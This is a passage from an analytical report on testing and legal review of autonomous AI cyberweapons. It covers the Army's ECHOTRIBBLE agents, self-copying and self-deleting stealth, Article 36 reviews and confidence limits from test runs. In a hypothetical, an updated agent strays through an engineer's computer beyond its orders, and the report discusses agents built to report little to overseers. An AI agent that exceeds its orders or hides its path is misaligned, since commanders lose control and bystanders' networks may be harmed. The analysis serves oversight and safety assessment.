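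When DOT&E worked with the developers, it tried to add three things they often left out: a more representative environment, systematic variation of the conditions, and opponents who think and react.

Developers left these things out to save time, which matters when a tool may soon stop working. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in 2019 that the command's tools "rarely last six months", while a guided bomb might stay useful for a decade. If a tool has six months before the adversary fixes the flaw it depends on, three months of testing use up half that time. This is a good reason to test quickly and to build ranges in advance. It is a weaker reason to skip realistic tests, since a tool that fails on its first use may alert the defenders and become useless anyway. DOT&E concluded that offensive tools should always go through operational testing before operators receive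 them.

### The joint architecture in 2025

By fiscal 2025 the office's main concern was the Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture, the system that American cyber forces work from. Through it, Cyber Command plans to connect its data platform, command system, training environment, attack platform, tools and sensors. DOT&E's *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)* reports that nobody ran an operational test of the whole architecture in that year or the year before. The office had too little data to judge, even preliminarily, whether the architecture was effective, suitable for its users, or able to keep working under cyberattack.

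The finding is that evidence is missing, and the architecture may still work well. Some components were tested, and the training environment, where teams rehearse missions, was tested regularly. But most of the testing examined how well the components withstand cyberattacks. Such testing matters because an adversary who broke into the attack platform could learn what American forces were planning, but a commander can't use it to judge whether an attack launched from the platform would stop the depot's pumps.

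Speed was again the explanation. Developers release new versions of each component on separate schedules, faster than the services' test agencies can test them, so the services field software with insufficient testing. Even if every component passed its own test, a change in one could break its connection to another, and only a test of the whole system would reveal the problem. Cyber Command had begun to respond by naming a lead agency for operational testing, and DOT&E approved an overall test strategy in the last quarter of the fiscal year. DOT&E still had to repeat its recommendations from 2023 and 2024, including one for a regular schedule of operational tests.

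An earlier version of Instruction 3600.03, with the same title, had been in force since January 2022, but components of the architecture still reached operators with too little testing. A written rule was therefore not enough by itself. According to DOT&E, shortages of experts, intelligence, test infrastructure and time hold testing back. The 2026 instruction can require a service to budget for tests, but it doesn't supply any of these resources.

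In its annual report for 2025, DOT&E said it planned to overhaul test policy and to draw on data from a programme's whole life, including contractors' tests, developmental tests and early use in operations, with diagnostics built into the software. For software that changes every few weeks, this could yield much more evidence than an occasional large test. The approach suits an attack tool less well, because contractors' tests mainly show that a tool runs, and diagnostics that send data back from the depot's network could reveal the operation.

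### ECHOTRIBBLE

ECHOTRIBBLE could be one of the first AI tools subject to the new rules. Army Cyber Command wants the programme's AI agents to find targets in computer networks and "neutralize" them, which could mean disabling them permanently or temporarily, or deleting them. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes the programme using documents that the Army sent to possible contractors, which focus mainly on offensive missions.

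The Army is asking for a great deal of autonomy. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a public page for vendors specifies "minimal human oversight" and operation in contested networks, cloud systems and "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to outside networks. *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes Biddle's report, adds that the Army could set "predefined triggers" for what to attack and where, but also wants "Self-Directed Behavior". The agents would move from device to device, send back as little as possible and delete themselves when finished.

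Once software is inside an air-gapped network, its operators can't call it back and usually can't reach it at all, so it has to make its own decisions or follow rules written beforehand.

Army Cyber Command's present practice is more cautious, at least in defence. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that humans were still responsible for all risk when agents search the military's own networks for intruders. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* quotes him as saying that the command had not "turned any agents loose" to take risks on their own behalf. The two positions are compatible if a commander accepts the whole risk before launch. The commander would then rely almost entirely on the tests, because there would be little chance to correct the agent afterwards.

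#### Schedule

The Army and its partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, presented the idea to 43 people from 29 organisations in June 2026. Companies submitted 65 papers, five companies gave presentations in early October, and the assessors chose one bid on 8 October. The center has not named the winner. According to slides from the June event, a prototype was due around 23 November, about six months after the start of work.

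Those two figures are no longer compatible. Six months of work ending on 23 November would have had to start in late May, before the June event. The contract was not yet in place on 8 October, so six months of work would run until April 2027 at the earliest. Either the company had to work much faster than the slides assumed, or the November date slipped. It is not publicly known whether a prototype has arrived.

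#### Testing

Little is public about how the Army will test the agents. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about preventing accidental damage. It may still have a test plan, since the armed forces classify or restrict much of their work on cyber weapons. ECHOTRIBBLE appears to fall under Instruction 3600.03, which requires tests before operational use, because it is an Army attack tool with AI logic. The Army may receive a prototype before most of those tests without breaking any rule, and testers may then use the prototype in them.

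The framework would be hard to apply to several features the Army wants, including self-copying. In an example from the June slides, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes tailored copies of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 PC. Each copy is in effect a modified tool, but no developer is there to report the change and recommend a new test. Testers would have to examine the copying process on many kinds of device, not just the copies it made on the range.

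Copying also multiplies small risks. In an invented example, each new copy makes three more, giving 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 copies after three rounds. If each has a 1% chance of straying outside its scope and the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one strays is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. In practice, copies of the same program would tend to fail together, so straying would be less likely but would involve more copies when it happened. At the depot, where the orders cover only two machines, the first copy on an office computer would already violate them.

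Stealth makes it harder to learn from real operations. Evaluators are supposed to keep assessing a tool with data from its use, but an agent that reports little and then deletes itself leaves them little data. On a range, they can record everything the agent does on every machine. After an attack on the real depot, they might learn that the pumps stopped but never find out which computers the agent had passed through.

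Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security company Abundant, raised the same concern to Biddle: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an adversary who controls its operations from computers inside an American water utility. The agent might take down the utility on its way to the target. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, doubted that current public AI has the knowledge of the world that lets a soldier recognise a bad idea. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called it "incredibly dangerous" to give such systems a mandate to neutralise threats. All three were judging a plan, because the Army had only just chosen a bid. Good engineering could reduce the risks they describe.

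Anderson's example would also be demanding to test, because the builders would have to copy both the adversary's network and the networks between the launch point and the target, including ones that belong to bystanders.

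## Legal review and the evidence it needs

A weapon that cannot avoid harming bystanders may be unlawful as well as unreliable. Before an armed force adopts an agent like the one for the depot, its lawyers may have to decide whether the law of war allows the agent's use, and they depend on testers for many of the facts.

### Who must review a weapon

The duty to review comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

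Each state reviews its own weapons. Some governments wanted an international body to do it, but the proposal won little support, according to Goussac and Liivoja's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy. States publish little about their reviews, so outsiders can seldom tell what test evidence the lawyers saw.

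The United States has not joined the treaty. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, Lieber Institute, 2025) reports that scholars disagree on whether customary law, which binds states without a treaty, contains the same duty. Pentagon policy has nonetheless required legal reviews of weapons since 1974. In answers to a Swedish research institute, the Department of Defense (2017) traced the practice to the First World War, when Army lawyers approved a new armour-piercing bullet. The department has no single review office, and each service's lawyers review that service's weapons.

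In 2017, the Pentagon said its policy did not specifically require legal review of new methods of warfare, although its lawyers advised on them where appropriate. This matters little for most weapons, but it matters for an agent because an agent chooses its own methods. Instruction 3600.03 also leaves tactics out of the required tests, so both lawyers and testers could overlook how an agent chooses its methods, which is what most needs attention.

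### Whether the depot agent is a weapon

The Department of Defense's law of war manual (2015) requires a legal review of weapons that use cyber capabilities. It also says that not every cyber capability is a weapon, and it leaves the details to each service. The manual's 2023 revision left the cyber chapter unchanged since December 2016, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. Major Emily Bobenrieth, an Army lawyer, still cited the passage on legal review in the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025).

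Whether the depot agent counts as a weapon depends on whose definition the lawyers use. Air Force Instruction 51-402, issued in 2011, required lawyers to review any software intended to disrupt, deny or degrade an adversary's systems, unless its only purpose was to gain access for collecting data. An agent that stops fuel pumps would clearly need a review. The Pentagon said in 2017 that it was reviewing the Air Force's policy in order to reissue it, so the 2011 wording may no longer apply.

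Brown and Metcalf (2014), in *Easier Said Than Done*, proposed a much narrower definition, covering only an object made or obtained for the "primary purpose of killing, maiming, injuring, damaging or destroying". Brown had been the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, and Metcalf held the same post at the Marine Corps' cyber headquarters. The commander wants the pumps stopped for six hours and left undamaged, so the depot agent probably falls outside their definition.

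The *Tallinn Manual*, which legal experts wrote at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), is influential but binds no state. Its first edition defined a cyber weapon as any cyber means capable, by design or use, of causing injury or physical damage. An agent that can send any command to a pump controller could presumably wreck the pumps, so it would be a weapon even if nobody meant to use it to cause damage.

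A test result can also affect whether an operation is legally classified as an "attack". Bobenrieth reports that most of the experts behind the second edition, *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, treated a loss of function as damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. The operation may not be an attack if the depot's pumps restart by themselves, but it probably is one if the seals on the twenty-year-old pump fail while it stands idle. A range with a new pump would not reproduce that failure, so both the lawyers and the engineers would reach the wrong conclusion.

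American rules on autonomous weapons do not fill the gap, because the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), expressly excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. Bobenrieth nonetheless cites it as ensuring that lawyers review the AI systems the United States acquires. Under the directive, a drone that selects its own targets may need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use, but the depot agent needs neither approval. Tan argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

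### What the reviewer must conclude

A tool is not unlawful merely because it is new, but an American reviewer would probably ask whether it is "inherently indiscriminate". A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. The Department of Defense gives the example of a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems.

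For the first part of the question, lawyers need to know how the tool recognises its target and what it does on a network where the target is missing. With fixed-logic malware, developers can point to the code that checks for the target, and testers can run the program on machines that should fail the check. With an agent, lawyers need a log of every machine it touched during tests on a range where the civilian machines work well enough for the agent to misuse them.

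For the second part, testers have to find out whether the tool spreads, whether it stops on time and whether an operator can halt it. The CCDCOE's teaching scenario *Legal review of cyber weapons* concerns malware that can destroy military equipment but is also expected to impair civilian systems temporarily as it spreads towards its target. A lawyer would want to know how many civilian systems it impairs, for how long and whether they recover. Testers can measure recovery on a range, but the accuracy of their estimate of how many systems are affected depends on how well the range represents the networks outside the target.

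The standard for passing is low. Reviewers consider a weapon's normal or expected use and ban it outright only if nobody could use it lawfully. Brown and Metcalf found it hard to imagine any cyber technique that would fail. A single clean run on the copy of the depot is some evidence that the agent can reach the controller without harming anything else, but it doesn't show that the agent usually does so. A commander can therefore infer little about an agent's reliability from its legal approval.

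The words "in some or all circumstances" allow lawyers to give a more useful answer by approving a tool with conditions. They might permit the depot agent only against controllers that run nothing except fuel pumps. Buchan (2026) argues that reviews should show commanders how to use complex technologies such as AI lawfully. To write such conditions, lawyers need tests in which the agent fails, because successful runs alone don't show its limits.

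When a system makes legal judgements itself, Vestner and Borgesano want reviewers to also consider the rules of distinction (attack only military objectives), proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage) and precaution before anyone uses the system. Commanders normally apply these rules, but an agent that decides on its own whether the engineer's computer is a lawful target has taken over part of that work. The tests would then need to include situations in which the right decision is to stop.

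Whether an agent stays in scope does not settle whether an attack is lawful. Under the Pentagon's manual, planners generally need not count brief losses of internet service or mere inconvenience when they weigh civilian harm. If the agent enters the depot's office network and the office's email fails for ten minutes, the agent has broken its orders but probably not the law. If it stays on the two permitted machines and the sprinklers lose water during a fire, civilians may die. The attack may still have been lawful, because proportionality concerns the harm that planners expected, and nobody knew about the sprinkler pump. However, planners must take feasible precautions, which could include looking for such connections. Testers should therefore record every side effect and let the lawyers decide which ones matter.

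Goussac and Liivoja point out that a reviewer has to foresee a tool's effects in its expected use, which is difficult when nobody can explain how a machine-learning system gets from input to output. The company that built the system may have extensive performance data, but contracts and trade secrets can keep reviewers from seeing it. Vestner and Borgesano suggest cyber ranges as another source of evidence, though they warn that reproducing reality on one is still particularly complex.

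### Reviewing a tool apart from its target

Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, explained in 2012 that US lawyers first check whether a new weapon is unlawful in itself and later check each operation that uses it. People in this debate disagree about whether the first check achieves much for cyber tools, but nobody proposes dropping the second.

Brown and Metcalf thought that legal review of cyber weapons often achieved little. Their example was an old office prank in which someone jams a fax machine by sending it an endless loop of black paper. A lawyer asked to review the weapon would have to choose between the telephone, the fax machine and the paper, none of which makes sense. The lawyer can instead review the plan to use them against a particular office. Many cyber operations are similar, because a skilled person does the damage with ordinary commands and a stolen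 password.

Brown and Metcalf also argued that programmers usually build a cyber tool for one operation and keep changing it until the last moment, so a review of the tool alone would be too general, and the tool might be obsolete before the lawyers finished. The two would rely instead on an operational review, in which lawyers consider the tool, the target and the planned techniques together.

They acknowledged that a force could then waste money on a tool it could never lawfully use. To avoid this, they proposed that states issue general opinions on whole categories of tools, such as those that spread as worms. This is somewhat inconsistent with their view of Stuxnet, where they called a separate analysis of the worm futile because spreading was not itself an attack. They also accepted that, under their definition, a state could cause serious physical harm without using a "weapon".

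Supporters of early review want to catch an unlawful tool before anyone depends on it. Article 36 applies from the study of a weapon onwards, and Vestner and Borgesano recommend starting as early as possible. An early reviewer also has more time than a lawyer advising a commander just before an operation. Germany combines the two approaches by reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning. In a 2021 statement reproduced in the CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, it said that weapon reviews complement the duty to take precautions in attack.

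The better approach depends on the tool. If developers build malware only for the depot, its normal use is an attack on the depot, so there is little point in judging it separately from its target. A good test on a copy of the depot then provides evidence for both reviews.

The argument from the fax machine is weaker for an agent built for many networks. When a person chooses the tactics, lawyers can examine only the plan beforehand, but the software that chooses an agent's tactics exists months before the operation, and testers can run it on many different networks. An early review is therefore more useful for such an agent than for the tools Brown and Metcalf had in mind. It still can't replace the operational review, because runs on other networks wouldn't reveal what else is connected to the depot's controller.

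Bobenrieth reports that a panel of legal experts expected commanders to watch for signs that an AI system was behaving in unintended ways, and to judge in real time whether its use was still lawful. Commanders could hardly do this with agents like those planned for ECHOTRIBBLE, which would report as little as possible.

### When the model changes after the review

Suppose the depot agent passes its legal review in March, and in May its supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer version. The program around the model, the agent's instructions and the list of actions it can take all stay the same. Lawyers would disagree about whether the agent needs a new review, depending on whose standard they applied.

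| Whose standard | What triggers a new review | The depot agent in May |
|---|---|---|
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | A "significant" change, but not a minor one that leaves operational effects alone | Depends on how its behaviour has changed |
| Air Force, 2011 | Any modification | Needs a new review |
| Belgium | A modification that alters the weapon's function | Probably needs none if its task is the same |
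| Directive 3000.09 | Algorithms that differ substantially, taking the system outside its earlier approval | Exempt, because it is a cyber tool |
| Brown and Metcalf | Each operation, whether or not the tool has changed | Lawyers review it together with the depot |

The Belgian position comes from an officer quoted by the ICRC and concerns weapons in general. Vestner and Borgesano propose applying the Tallinn standard to AI but concede that significant changes are hard to distinguish from minor ones. None of the five clearly binds an American force that updates a cyber agent today, so the decision would probably fall to the service's own lawyers.

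Brown and Metcalf objected to the Air Force rule because programmers may change a tool many times a day. They also rejected a threshold based on the share of code that had changed, since a small edit can have a large effect. The update in May makes such a threshold even less useful. The program around the model did not change, so the share is zero unless lawyers also count the model, in which case it may be almost 100 percent.

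The Tallinn standard is more sensible, but nobody can apply it just by reading the supplier's release notes. Testers have to run the new version to find out whether the update affects what the agent does, so it is more practical to test first and then decide whether the change is significant enough for a new legal review. Testers could repeat the March runs on the same copy and compare the two sets of logs.

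Some of the March evidence is still valid after the update. If testers measured how the pumps behave after a six-hour stop, that result still holds because it concerns the pumps rather than the model. If the surrounding program blocks connections to the office, tests of the block remain useful, though the new model may try ways around it that the old one never did. Evidence about the agent's choices is the least secure because, until someone repeats those tests, it describes a model the agent no longer uses.

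In a hypothetical example, the plant-data server rejects the agent's instruction in 40 of the March runs, and the agent ends its attempt each time. In May, testers repeat those 40 runs with the new model, and in 12 of them the agent goes through the engineer's computer and stops the pumps. The update raises the agent's success rate, and the agent may well pass the basic legal test again because it can still reach the controller without harming civilians. But the commander no longer has evidence that the agent follows its orders, and the lawyers have to reconsider their approval if they gave it on condition that the agent stay on two machines.

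An armed force can avoid some of this by keeping its own copy of the approved model and refusing updates. Goussac and Liivoja note that AI systems need changes to maintain or improve their safety and effectiveness, and they compare acquiring some of these systems to buying a service. Freezing the model keeps the March evidence relevant for longer, but it also leaves the agent with any faults the supplier has since corrected.

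## What a given number of test runs can prove

Testers who rerun the depot agent after an update have to decide how many clean runs are enough. The Pentagon asks for a measurable degree of confidence in a tool, but its instruction sets no minimum number of runs. A short calculation can give one, but it assumes that the runs resemble the real operation, and adding more runs doesn't make that assumption true.

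### Runs without a failure

Suppose the agent runs 60 times on a copy of the depot and never leaves its two permitted machines. Let *p* be the chance that it strays in any one run. The chance of a clean run is then 1 − *p*, and if the runs are independent of one another, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high value of *p* would make 60 clean runs very unlikely, so testers can rule it out. By convention, they rule out any value that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time. The highest value left solves

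(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 runs this is 4.9%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so 3/*n* is a good approximation. Statisticians call the 4.9% figure a 95% upper confidence limit. It means that an agent that strays in more than 4.9% of runs would have less than a one in twenty chance of producing 60 clean runs. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent strays in fewer than 4.9% of runs.

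Lower limits take more runs. The times below assume twenty copies of the depot and fifteen minutes for each run and reset.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time on twenty copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 minutes |
| 5% | 59 | 45 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | Just under 4 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About a day and a half |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 16 days |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | About 4,300 years |

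If the agent strays once in 60 runs, the limit rises from 4.9% to 7.7%, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 4,740 runs instead of 2,995. If testers then correct the fault, the careful course is to start counting again from zero rather than keep the other 59 runs. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, warn against assuming that a correction works, because it can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in the correction except to run the software for a long time without trouble.

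Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, point out that a thousand test inputs help little if nobody can determine the correct result for each. At the depot, anyone can see whether the pumps stopped. To tell whether the agent stayed in scope, testers need a complete log of its actions, because they will count a run as clean if the log misses its out-of-scope actions.

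Counting actions instead of runs makes the upper limit on the failure rate look smaller but adds no evidence. If each run contains 200 actions, 60 clean runs contain 12,000 clean actions, which gives a limit of about 0.025% per action. But the next run also contains 200 actions, so the limit for the whole run is still 4.9%.

A limit that looks acceptable for one operation may be too high for several. If the agent strays in 4.9% of operations, the chance that it strays at least once in ten is 1 − 0.951¹⁰, or about 39%.

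### Runs are not targets

Suppose instead that the builders were unsure how the depot was set up, so they made five replicas with different settings, and testers ran the agent 12 times on each. All 60 runs were clean. The 4.9% limit would still apply if failures were equally likely on every network and came only from the agent's own randomness.

Often a failure depends on the network. If the agent can't handle a certain version of the controller's software, it will fail every time on a replica that has it and never on the others. The testers then learn no more from 12 runs on each of the five replicas than from one run on each. For variation between targets, *n* is therefore 5, not 60, and the limit is 45%. An agent that fails on 45% of all networks like the depot would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing on five chosen at random.

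Most agents will fall between these extremes. Statisticians often roughly correct for repeated measurements of the same thing by replacing *n* with *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the number of runs per replica and *r* measures how alike runs on the same replica are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 12 runs on each of five replicas, the results are as follows.

| *r* | Effective number of runs | Limit on the failure rate |
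|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | About 29 | About 10% |
| 0.5 | About 9 | About 28% |
| 1 | 5 | 45% |

Testers would normally estimate *r* by checking whether failures cluster on particular replicas. If there were no failures, they can't do this, so they can't tell which row applies.

Salako and Zhao's *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) derives a limit on the failure rate from failure-free tests without assuming that the tests are independent. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. Salako and Zhao include the assessor's doubts about independence in that prior belief. The model in their *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) has two unknowns: the chance that a run fails, and the chance that the next run fails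 if the last one did. This model suits runs that affect each other, for example because a reset left some files behind, but it can't replace evidence from more networks.

To lower the between-target limit to 5%, testers would need a clean result on each of 59 different replicas. The replicas would also have to be a fair sample of the networks the depot might have. Replicas built from the same intelligence share its mistakes, so if nobody knows about the sprinkler pump, all 59 will lack it.

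The conditions of each run matter in the same way. Suppose testers ran 54 of the 60 runs with busy afternoon traffic and only six with quiet night traffic, but the operation will take place at night. If traffic affects the agent, only the six night runs are relevant, and the limit is 39%. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, recommend testing each class of conditions in proportion to how often it occurs in use, and give a method for calculating a limit when the proportions don't match. The attackers can choose the hour, but they can't control whether the depot's staff are hunting for an intruder that night, and they may not know how often that happens.

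### The unknown target

The calculations so far assume that the real depot is at least the kind of network the replicas represent, which may not be true. Littlewood and Strigini suggest handling this uncertainty cautiously, by estimating the chance that the assumption holds and supposing that the system fails whenever it doesn't.

Say the planners judge that there is a 20% chance that the depot differs from every replica in a way that matters, and they know nothing about how the agent would behave there. In the worst case, it always fails on such a network. On a network like the replicas, its failure rate is at most 4.9%, if the 60 runs count as independent. The worst-case failure probability is then

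0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.049 = 0.24, or about 24%.

With 2,995 clean runs, the worst case would be 20.1%. More runs could never bring it below 20%, but better intelligence about the depot could. If the planners halved the 20% that way, the original 60 runs would give a worst case of 14%. If they keep the original intelligence but treat those runs as only five independent cases, the worst case is 56%.

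The 24% combines a confidence limit (4.9%), which is based on how often a test procedure would mislead people who relied on it, with a judged probability (20%), which measures the strength of the planners' belief. The result is a useful warning, but it is neither a confidence limit nor a true probability.

Planners can avoid the mixture by using beliefs throughout. For someone who starts out completely ignorant and then sees *n* successes in *n* trials, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success next time as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 60 clean runs this is 61/62, so the chance of failure is 1.6%. The worst case becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.016, or about 21%, with the same floor of 20%. This figure is a proper probability, but it assumes that every failure rate was equally plausible before the tests.

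Assuming that a tool will go out of scope on every unfamiliar network is often too pessimistic for fixed-logic malware, which usually stalls there. That assumption is more reasonable for an agent, which may try another route.

Makers of self-driving cars face a milder version of this problem when a car moves to a new city. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) presents a method for combining results from the old city with partial knowledge of how the failure rates in the two cities are related. If assessors have good reason to think the new streets are no harder, they can rely on much of the old evidence. Planners rarely have good reason to think a real network is no harder than their copy of it, because the real one has defenders and connections they haven't seen.

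Another approach is to start with a small deployment and expand it as evidence of safe operation builds up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes one version, called confidence bootstrapping, which limits early risk while the predictions are still weak. An attacker can seldom work like this, because the first use may alert the defenders and there is only one depot to attack.

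### Covering the configurations

Testers can reduce the uncertainty about the target by varying the settings they are unsure of. Suppose the planners have 12 yes-or-no questions about the depot, such as whether a backup runs at night and whether the database is an old version. The answers can combine in 2¹² = 4,096 ways, and testing each combination once would take about two days on twenty copies.

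If only one or two settings at a time cause a failure, far fewer runs are enough. Two settings can combine in four ways: yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no. Seven well-chosen runs include all four for every pair among the 12 settings. *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) restates the theorem behind this, which shows that six runs can cover every pair for up to ten settings, and seven runs for up to 15.

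The seven runs are easy to construct. In the first run, every setting is "yes". In the other six, each setting is "yes" exactly twice, and no two settings are "yes" in the same two runs. Six runs form 15 different pairs, enough for 12 settings. Any two settings are both "yes" in the first run. Because their other "yes" runs differ, each is "yes" in some run where the other is "no". Together they are "yes" in at most four of the six runs, so both are "no" in at least two.

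This method, called pairwise testing, can miss any failure that needs three settings at once. Any three yes-or-no settings have eight combinations, so seven runs always leave out at least one. Suppose the agent fails only when the backup is running, the database is old and the controller is not in maintenance mode. That is true of 512 of the 4,096 configurations, or one in eight. The first run has the controller in maintenance mode, and the other six may never combine a running backup with an old database, so the agent could complete all seven runs without failing.

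Kuhn and colleagues report that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of the faults in a system. In a NASA database application, a single setting or input triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in the systems they examined needed a combination of more than six settings or inputs. Stronger coverage takes surprisingly few runs. Choi and colleagues describe a set of 24 runs that covers every four-way combination of 12 settings.

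This is a good reason to choose configurations deliberately instead of repeating one favourite, though the evidence comes from ordinary software such as browsers and medical devices. Covering combinations also doesn't measure a failure rate. Even if testers had picked the seven configurations at random, seven runs without a failure would only put an upper limit of 35% on that rate.

Randomness in the agent means each configuration needs more test runs. If the agent strays in 10% of runs on some configuration, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testers need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing the 24 chosen configurations 29 times each takes 696 runs, or about nine hours on twenty copies. Doing the same for all 4,096 configurations takes 118,784 runs, or about two months.

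### Why an agent enlarges the problem

A list of settings describes the network only at the start of a run. Each action the agent then takes can change what it sees next by opening a connection, filling a log or alerting a defender. If the agent has four possible actions at each of ten steps, a single configuration allows 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of actions, and 4,096 configurations allow about 4.3 billion.

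The large number of possible sequences matters less than it seems to, because most are very unlikely and the zero-failure limit doesn't depend on how many there are. Sixty runs without a failure give a limit of 4.9% for an agent, just as they do for simpler software, as long as the test conditions are a fair sample of the conditions of use.

The overall limit may not apply when the real network sends the agent down a route that was rare on the copy. Suppose the plant-data server rejected the agent's instruction in three of the 60 runs, and the agent gave up each time. Across all 60 runs, the limit for straying is 4.9%. But if the server at the real depot rejects the instruction every time, only those three runs show what the agent does next, and the limit from three clean runs is 63%. If the server had never rejected an instruction during the tests, there would be no evidence of how the agent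 responds to a rejection.

Testers can deal with some of these cases by making the server reject the instruction in 60 runs and watching what the agent does. This is much more useful than another 60 runs on the usual route. They can do the same for other events they expect to matter, such as a lost connection or an account that stops working. An agent may still reach a situation that the testers did not think to create.

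Researchers saw part of this problem long before language models. Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995), in *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, noted that a planning program can fail even after its developers have removed every bug, because of how such programs work. They measured reliability as the probability that the system could plan and carry out a response before a deadline. The depot agent could also fail without a faulty line of code for developers to find and correct.

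### Very high reliability

Some purposes require more test runs than anyone could carry out. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined systems such as flight controls, where the acceptable chance of failure may be one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this standard would fail about once in ten billion hours. On average, it would take about 1.14 million years to see one failure on one test machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

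The two NASA researchers considered ways around this. One was to track how quickly a program improves as developers fix its faults, and to extrapolate. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and they fail independently, two will almost never fail together. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would need the same impractically long test runs they were trying to avoid.

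Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. The observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of running for a billion more. Evidence from other sources, such as the developers' record on earlier projects, helps only a little. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international safety standard, acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by testing.

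A commander attacking a fuel depot probably doesn't need a failure rate anywhere near one in a billion. Butler and Finelli also made an exception for systems that are used slowly but can be tested quickly, and a cyber tool used a few times a year seems to qualify. Testers with twenty copies could support an upper limit of 0.01% on the failure rate in about 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry never assumed a lower rate than this for safety-critical software. The number of test runs required therefore matters most when a mistake could kill many people, for instance if the agent might reach the controls of a chemical plant.

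Littlewood and Strigini also warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, which matters even when the goal is modest. They knew of no way to predict from tests in one environment how reliable a program would be in another. Engineers can test a bridge with twice its normal load and then trust it with less, but nobody had an equivalent measure of how demanding one network is for software compared with another. The 16 days of tests would therefore support a strict limit for the copy, but they wouldn't show how much of it carries over to the depot.

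### Building limits into the tool

If testing can't show that a tool is safe everywhere, its developers can try to restrict what it can do, so that testers have less to prove. Engineers of safety-critical systems often work this way. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that reliability analysis is practical only if designers keep the number of interacting parts low. Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend putting critical safety functions in separate, simple subsystems.

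Bellovin, Landau and Lin applied this idea to cyber weapons in a 2017 paper. They argued that a weapon is fit for targeted use if attackers can direct it at chosen targets and it does little significant harm to anything else. Developers can achieve this by making the weapon check technical details of the machine it has reached, such as a controller's model and configuration or even serial numbers, and keep its harmful part inactive unless they match the intended target's. Stuxnet had built-in limits of this kind. The three researchers acknowledged that the approach requires very detailed intelligence, and that nobody can monitor a dependency without knowing it exists.

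This is a strong reply for fixed-logic malware, because testers only have to show that the check works, including on machines that almost match the target. They no longer have to show that the harmful part is safe on every network.

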